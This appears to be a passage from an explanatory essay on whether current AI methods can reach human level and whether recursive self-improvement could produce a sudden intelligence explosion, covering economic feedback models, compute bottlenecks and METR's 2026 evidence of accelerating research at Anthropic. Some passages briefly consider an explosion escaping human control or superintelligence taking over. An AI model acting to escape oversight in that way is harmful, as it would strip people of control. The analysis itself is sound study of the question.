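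Yann LeCun, who built the digit reader of 1989, thinks the missing part is a model of the physical world. He left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. According to 凤凰网, he argued in Seoul in October 2026 that language is easy because the next word is fairly predictable, and that the same approach suits programming and mathematics. Most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict. He said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, yet no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere.

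LeCun instead proposes training a network to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the exact movement of every leaf. The system could then compare the likely results of different actions before choosing one. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts his company's funding at $1.03 billion. It also reports that papers from his circle supported this training goal mathematically but found that existing models of this kind were still brittle.

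The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been making a related argument since long before ChatGPT. The AI Impacts catalogue cites him for the claims that neural networks need too much data, confuse correlation with cause, and learn statistical patterns, whereas people learn abstract rules. In June 2025 he drew attention to an Apple experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Leading reasoning models could solve it with a few disks but mostly failed with eight, which takes 255 moves. Marcus noted that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a conventional program in 1957.

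Critics replied that the models had to write out every move and could easily have written a short program to solve the puzzle for any number of disks. Sinha and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the failure was temporary, since GPT-5 completed sums of over 2,000 steps later the same year.

### Why others expect present methods to suffice

Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the standard recipe of 2026 will not reach human level as it stands. They list what researchers are adding to it, including longer memory, continual learning and training in interactive environments. Each could extend present methods, as reinforcement learning extended pretraining. They therefore think that AI may evolve "relatively smoothly" to human level and beyond. But they do not rule out that some flaws will require major changes, especially any that come from training on a fixed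 collection of text.

They also offer a theoretical reason for optimism. Marcus Hutter, one of the report's authors, defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which works in two steps:

1. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and combines them to predict what each action would lead to.
2. It chooses the action with the best expected results.

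No agent does better than AIXI on average across all computable environments when simpler environments get more weight. Most of the difficulty in AIXI is prediction, which pretraining also teaches a network to do. A large enough network, trained on varied enough data and combined with planning, could in principle approach AIXI's performance. But no computer can run AIXI, and simple approximations to it need rapidly growing compute for steady gains. The theory contains no obstacle to the general approach, but also no estimate of the resources it would need.

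AI developers are more confident. OpenAI announced the beginning of the "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means roughly the same as human-level AI. That month, Patel (2026) used the heading "We're nowhere near the ceiling" for a discussion among three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

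Both sides have money at stake. OpenAI needs investors to believe in its methods, while LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever have all founded companies to develop alternatives. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that Sutskever's company has raised $7 billion. These critics also agree with the optimists that human-level AI is possible. Sutskever calls the human ability to learn "a proof that it can be done", although he allows that neurons may do more computing than people think. He expects systems that learn as well as people in five to twenty years, according to The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*.

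The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest, because they define "present methods" differently. In 2023, one researcher could have correctly said that scaling would fail without a way to reason at length, and another could have correctly said that developers would soon add one.

### What AI could do in late 2026

Systems built with current methods have achieved much more in mathematics and software than most critics expected. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues also mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated by OpenAI, many with computer-checked proofs. AI translated the 500,000-line Bun project into another programming language in under two weeks. Another system found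 nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, confirmed them and drafted fixes. A program that kept alternating between two bugs, as in Sutskever's example, could not have completed either software task.

Surprises continued into early December, when American security agencies and eight large companies urged a rapid change to new forms of encryption after recent advances in breaking the old ones (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). Mowshowitz warns that any list of the only things AI will ever do starts from a bad premise.

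These achievements are consistent with LeCun's view, since he had accepted that prediction suits mathematics and programming. Controlling a body is a better test of it. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of training in simulation, but that teaching a robot a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person learns it seemed "very out of reach". This supports LeCun's view that the physical world is the harder problem, but it does not show that more training in simulation would fail.

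Models also still make up answers when they do not know something. Genewein and colleagues list this among the flaws that might require a new approach, because training text does not mark which statements nobody could have known. They add that extensions of present methods have made every flaw on their list somewhat less serious in newer models, but they do not know whether that will continue.

Uneven ability is the strongest remaining evidence for Sutskever's view. Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and kept using another model for most of his work. The AI Impacts catalogue, which predates GPT-3, gives answering open-ended questions and manipulating objects with a robot arm as examples of decades-old goals that AI had not met. Language models now routinely answer open-ended questions, but manipulating objects with a robot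 arm remains difficult outside controlled settings.

No one has yet shown that a model can learn an unfamiliar job over several months as a capable person does, which would be the most direct test of continual learning. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November that AIs able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

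## Whether the limits rule out a sudden jump to superintelligence

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine, one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, would set off a chain of further improvements. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. He wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

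Good's definition makes the machine a better designer than people, but does not guarantee that the improvements continue. Suppose a machine builds a successor 10 percent more able than itself. If each successor does the same, ability doubles about every seven generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. The machines improve themselves in both cases, but only the constant gain produces an explosion, so whether one happens, and how fast, depends on the returns to AI research.

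People also mean different things by "sudden". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it took months or years. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports the figures for one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, rather than the same time as in exponential growth. Intelligence can't become infinite, so the trend must end, and the dispute is about how far above human level intelligence would get first.

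### A few insights or a mass of content

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether such a jump was likely on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence depends on a few design insights. He argued that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and are made of the same kinds of cell, yet only humans have been to the Moon. In his view, a project could therefore make little visible progress for years, find the last missing insight, and far surpass human level in weeks or even hours, while its competitors were still well behind.

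He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. At first, each neutron led on average to slightly less than one new neutron, so the reaction always died down. The last layer was like all the others, but once it was in place and the builders drew out the control rods, the average rose to 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes on its own.

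Hanson thought that a capable mind consists mostly of content: a vast number of particular facts, skills and methods that each help a little. He sympathized with Douglas Lenat's view of intelligence and praised Cyc during the debate. In his view, content accumulates slowly, and many groups contribute to it and buy or copy it from one another, so no single project could race ahead of the rest of the world.

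When DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from its rules alone in 2017, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that a simple program for one game is weak evidence about how much content a general mind needs. Language models have since partly supported both of them. As Yudkowsky would have expected, a single network design can learn languages, programming and mathematics, and a few ideas account for much of the gain in efficiency. But the design is useless until training has filled it with content from trillions of tokens, and the leading companies have stayed within months of one another, which fits Hanson's view. Hanson was wrong to look to Cyc, however, since training can put far more content into a network in months than Lenat's staff entered in decades.

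### Naam's model

In 2014 the futurist Ramez Naam tried to show with simple arithmetic that an intelligence explosion would fizzle, in two blog posts quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so a designer of ability N can build a mind of ability √N. An AI twice as able as the team that built it could then build one only √2, or about 1.4, times as able as the team. That is 70 percent of the first AI's own level, which Naam said is "not escape velocity".

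By the same rule, a human team of ability 1 could build only an AI of ability 1, so the AI in the example could never have existed. The follow-up post avoided this by assuming that a designer of ability 1 can build a mind of ability 2, which means that it can handle a difficulty of 2², or 4. The square law then gives this sequence:

1. The AI has an ability of 2, so it can handle a difficulty of 8 and builds a successor of ability √8, or 2.8.
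2. That successor can handle a difficulty of 11.3 and builds one of ability 3.4.
3. The next two have abilities of 3.7 and 3.8, and the series never passes 4.

Naam reported that almost any difficulty rising faster than intelligence itself produced this kind of leveling off.

Gwern's simplest objection is that an AI could copy itself using almost no resources, so no AI would have to accept a successor 70 percent as good. He also points out that the model gives every generation the same fixed amount of computation. If an AI can obtain more, the large amount of computation each step requires need not stop it.

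The model also assumes that each generation starts its design from scratch. Suppose instead that the AIs build on earlier work, that a mind of ability N does N units of research a year, and that reaching ability N takes N² units in total. Ability then rises by half a unit every year without limit, even though the total research required still grows with the square of ability.

Gwern's other objections would apply even if returns did diminish. An explosion could leave people behind and escape their control without going on forever, because what matters is the level it reaches. Even the version of Naam's model that levels off reaches four times the ability of the whole team that built the first AI, which would probably be enough for superintelligence.

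Returns to brain size have diminished too. A human has 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and Gwern doubts that each added neuron helped as much as the one before. Humans still came to dominate the planet. Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. The best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, judging by its rating, and Gwern calculates it would have won about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

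### Ideas that get harder to find

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated the case for an intelligence explosion more carefully. His central assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He listed three structural obstacles, or ways the space of possible minds might prevent an explosion. Intelligence might have a limit not far above the human level. Machines might get stuck at a point where no further improvement is within reach. Or returns might diminish, so that each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one.

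Chalmers thought that a 10 percent gain in ability would, if anything, lead to a larger gain in the next generation. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing.

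Thorstad's own case rests on economists' finding that good ideas become harder to find in many fields. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because good ideas would keep getting harder to find no matter who does the research.

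He also warns against assuming that a period of fast growth will continue. In 1960 a well-known model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. A lead of 400 rating points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1, so when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence. Thorstad can fairly reply that people who predict a thousandfold rise in intelligence should explain what they are measuring.

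His evidence from computer chips supports both sides. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, but chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years by putting in far more labor and money. Falling productivity therefore slows progress only if research effort grows too slowly to make up for it. The number of human researchers cannot double every few months for long, but the number of AI researchers might.

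### One number for the feedback loop

Economists combine these two effects in a single number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort spent on it so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the total effort required by 2^(1/r), while the number of researchers doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

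| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 11, 10, 8 | 6 years |
| 2 | 12, 8, 6, 4 | 3 years |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates, as in Yudkowsky's reactor. If r is below 1, progress slows but never stops. The revised version of Naam's model, which grows steadily, has an r of 0.5. Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, so the pattern Thorstad describes does not by itself rule out an explosion.

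In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. They got about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth used such figures to assess what would happen if AI took over AI research, and considered acceleration a serious possibility. Better software can make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, which raises r. But r should be adjusted down because past research also benefited from a growing supply of chips for experiments, and because returns may fall as software approaches its limits. In related work Davidson gave a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range, the chance that it is above 1 is about 58 percent.

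Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assumed that the efficiency of AI software had tripled each year, while the staff and experimental computing power used to improve it had also tripled. Equal growth in inputs and output gives an r of 1, exactly on the boundary. Their listed estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to 10-fold, so the true value of r could easily be on either side.

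The value of r can also change. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits further progress. If two stages of a calculation take equally long and AI makes one of them almost instant, the whole calculation is only about twice as fast. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

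### When computing power runs short

The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But these researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments.

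How much this matters depends on how well labor can substitute for computing power. Economists often use a formula like this one, which gives the two equal weight and has an exponent of −0.5:

research effort = (½ × L^(−0.5) + ½ × E^(−0.5))^(−2)

L is research labor and E is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. If labor rises to 100 and computing power stays at 1, the first term falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the sum is 0.55, and research effort is 3.3. With unlimited labor, the first term disappears and research effort is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so adding researchers, however brilliant, can speed progress up at most fourfold. The last column shows a more favorable formula, in which effort is the square root of L × E.

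| Research labor | Effort if labor is a poor substitute | Effort under the square-root formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 4 | Unlimited |

The two columns are almost the same at first, so a company whose researchers had become twice as productive could not tell from its progress so far whether it would later reach a cap.

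Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the matter in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power. This elasticity is about 0.67 in the capped column and 1 in the square-root column, and above 1, labor can replace computing power fairly easily. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which would mean no bottleneck. They then accounted for tests near the size of the leading models, which need more computing power as those models grow. The estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra labor is almost useless without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

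Better researchers can also get more out of each experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of its models with human researchers at making AI research decisions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

Suppose better decisions let a company learn as much from half the computing power. If that has the same effect as doubling its chips, the cap in the table rises from 4 to 8. But answering a question still takes some minimum number of experiments.

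Some ideas may need larger training runs, not just more experiments, since the transformer and other major advances helped most at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals the smaller of T × A and T × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing unless T also rises. They also suggest that the past may mislead here because researchers expected ever more compute and so had little reason to look for ideas that help at a fixed scale.

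AI can eventually relieve the shortage by earning money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model but expect it to be slower than the software loop, since factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition can also block construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

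### The evidence of 2026

The calculations with r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also asked in September 2026 whether the feedback loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured ability on Epoch AI's index, the ECI:

1. Software that is three times as efficient raises a model's score by about 7 points.
2. With r at 1, progress keeps its pace without extra people or chips only if those 7 points also triple the research effort.
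3. Each point must therefore add about 15 percent to research effort.

Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic estimated in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably smaller. But they also think the effect of each point is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

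Naam returned to the subject that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which used the same economic model and concluded that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of 9 and 15 percent imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Given the same 16 points, a gap as large as Naam's would mean that AI had raised research effort by only 30 to 60 percent, which is plausible if engineers overestimate how much it helps them. Naam wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, though he still expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology and acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

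Six weeks later METR published evidence of at least some acceleration. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup.

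The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on many of its tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), so it had a reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress. But METR took no payment for the work, and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards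 Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Part of the disagreement with Naam may come from which models people can see. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on including models that Anthropic had not released.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers must have become to double the rate of progress. Ability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and growth in compute had not sped up, so algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast as before. If labor and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, researchers' productivity must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas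 sooner, so researchers may now be about ten times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calls this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's employees informally estimate about twelve times.

Other evidence points to large gains in labor, but their size is uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates their productivity. Kwa (2026), also at METR, inferred from a similar figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

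If Cotra is right that labor has risen about tenfold, the third row of the table on computing power describes Anthropic's researchers. In that row, research effort rises 2.3-fold under the capped formula and 3.2-fold under the square-root formula. Both figures are roughly consistent with the speedup METR found, so we can't use that finding to determine whether research will soon reach a cap. Cotra's headline extrapolation, that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, requires that research not reach a cap soon.

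Davidson reaches a similar view by dividing the loop into three stages. He is much more confident than before that more capable AI means more research labor, but only slightly more confident that extra labor means more research. A doubling without faster growth in compute counts against the most extreme view, that labor barely helps. It does not test the view he finds more plausible, that compute caps the speedup at several times today's pace. He is also only a little more confident that research produces progress, because some of the acceleration had other causes. METR foresaw no major bottleneck over the following year, but Anthropic removed its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than he had thought but "far from inevitable".

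A capped loop could still bring very fast change. Genewein and colleagues estimate that chip performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, spending on chips 2.5-fold, and software efficiency threefold. Together these multiply the effective supply of compute about 11-fold a year. If software research ran four times as fast, a year's software gain would be 3^4, or 81-fold, and the total would be about 300-fold. Each year would then bring 2.4 years of progress at the present rate. A system that would otherwise take a decade would arrive in just over four years, if research didn't slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

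### Learning about the world takes time

All these models concern AI research, most of which happens inside computers. A superintelligence would also have to be better than people at medicine, engineering, business and war, where many of the facts it needs are not yet in any computer. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that this makes a sudden jump implausible. A chess program can look ahead because the rules give the exact result of every move, but Thomas Edison had no such rules for light bulbs and tested 1,600 materials looking for a good filament.

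The essay gives the example of a physics student who reaches the limits of current knowledge after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because they contain little that she doesn't already know. Understanding AI predicted that AI would likewise level off near human performance on many tasks once it had learned what people know.

In mathematics, AI systems went past the limits of human knowledge because a proof needs no new facts about the world. The objection is stronger in fields that require experiments. If a new drug takes one year of thinking and nine years of laboratory work and patient trials, a machine that thinks infinitely fast would only cut the total from ten years to nine.

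Greater intelligence can reduce the number of tests, however. A better theory of how materials behave when hot might have let Edison test far fewer of them, and with enough laboratories he could have tested them all at once. But running many tests at once doesn't shorten any single test, and people or robots have to build the laboratories. In an interview for the essay, Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could look for designs that work even if some measurements are slightly wrong, much as Lego bricks click together without careful adjustment. Nobody knows how many real problems have solutions like that.

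A leading training run takes months, so a series of these runs could not take AI from human level to superintelligence in a few days. A jump that fast would have to come from changes that need little retraining, such as better ways of using an existing model. More efficient software would also shorten the runs, since a model that needs a tenth of the compute can train in a tenth of the time on the same chips.

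Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow abilities, such as programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results quickly. AI might then be far ahead of people in those fields while it still had to wait for trials and sales figures to learn about medicine or management. They add that the gap between the two kinds of field could close quickly if AI's work on algorithms led it to discover how to learn from as few examples as people do.
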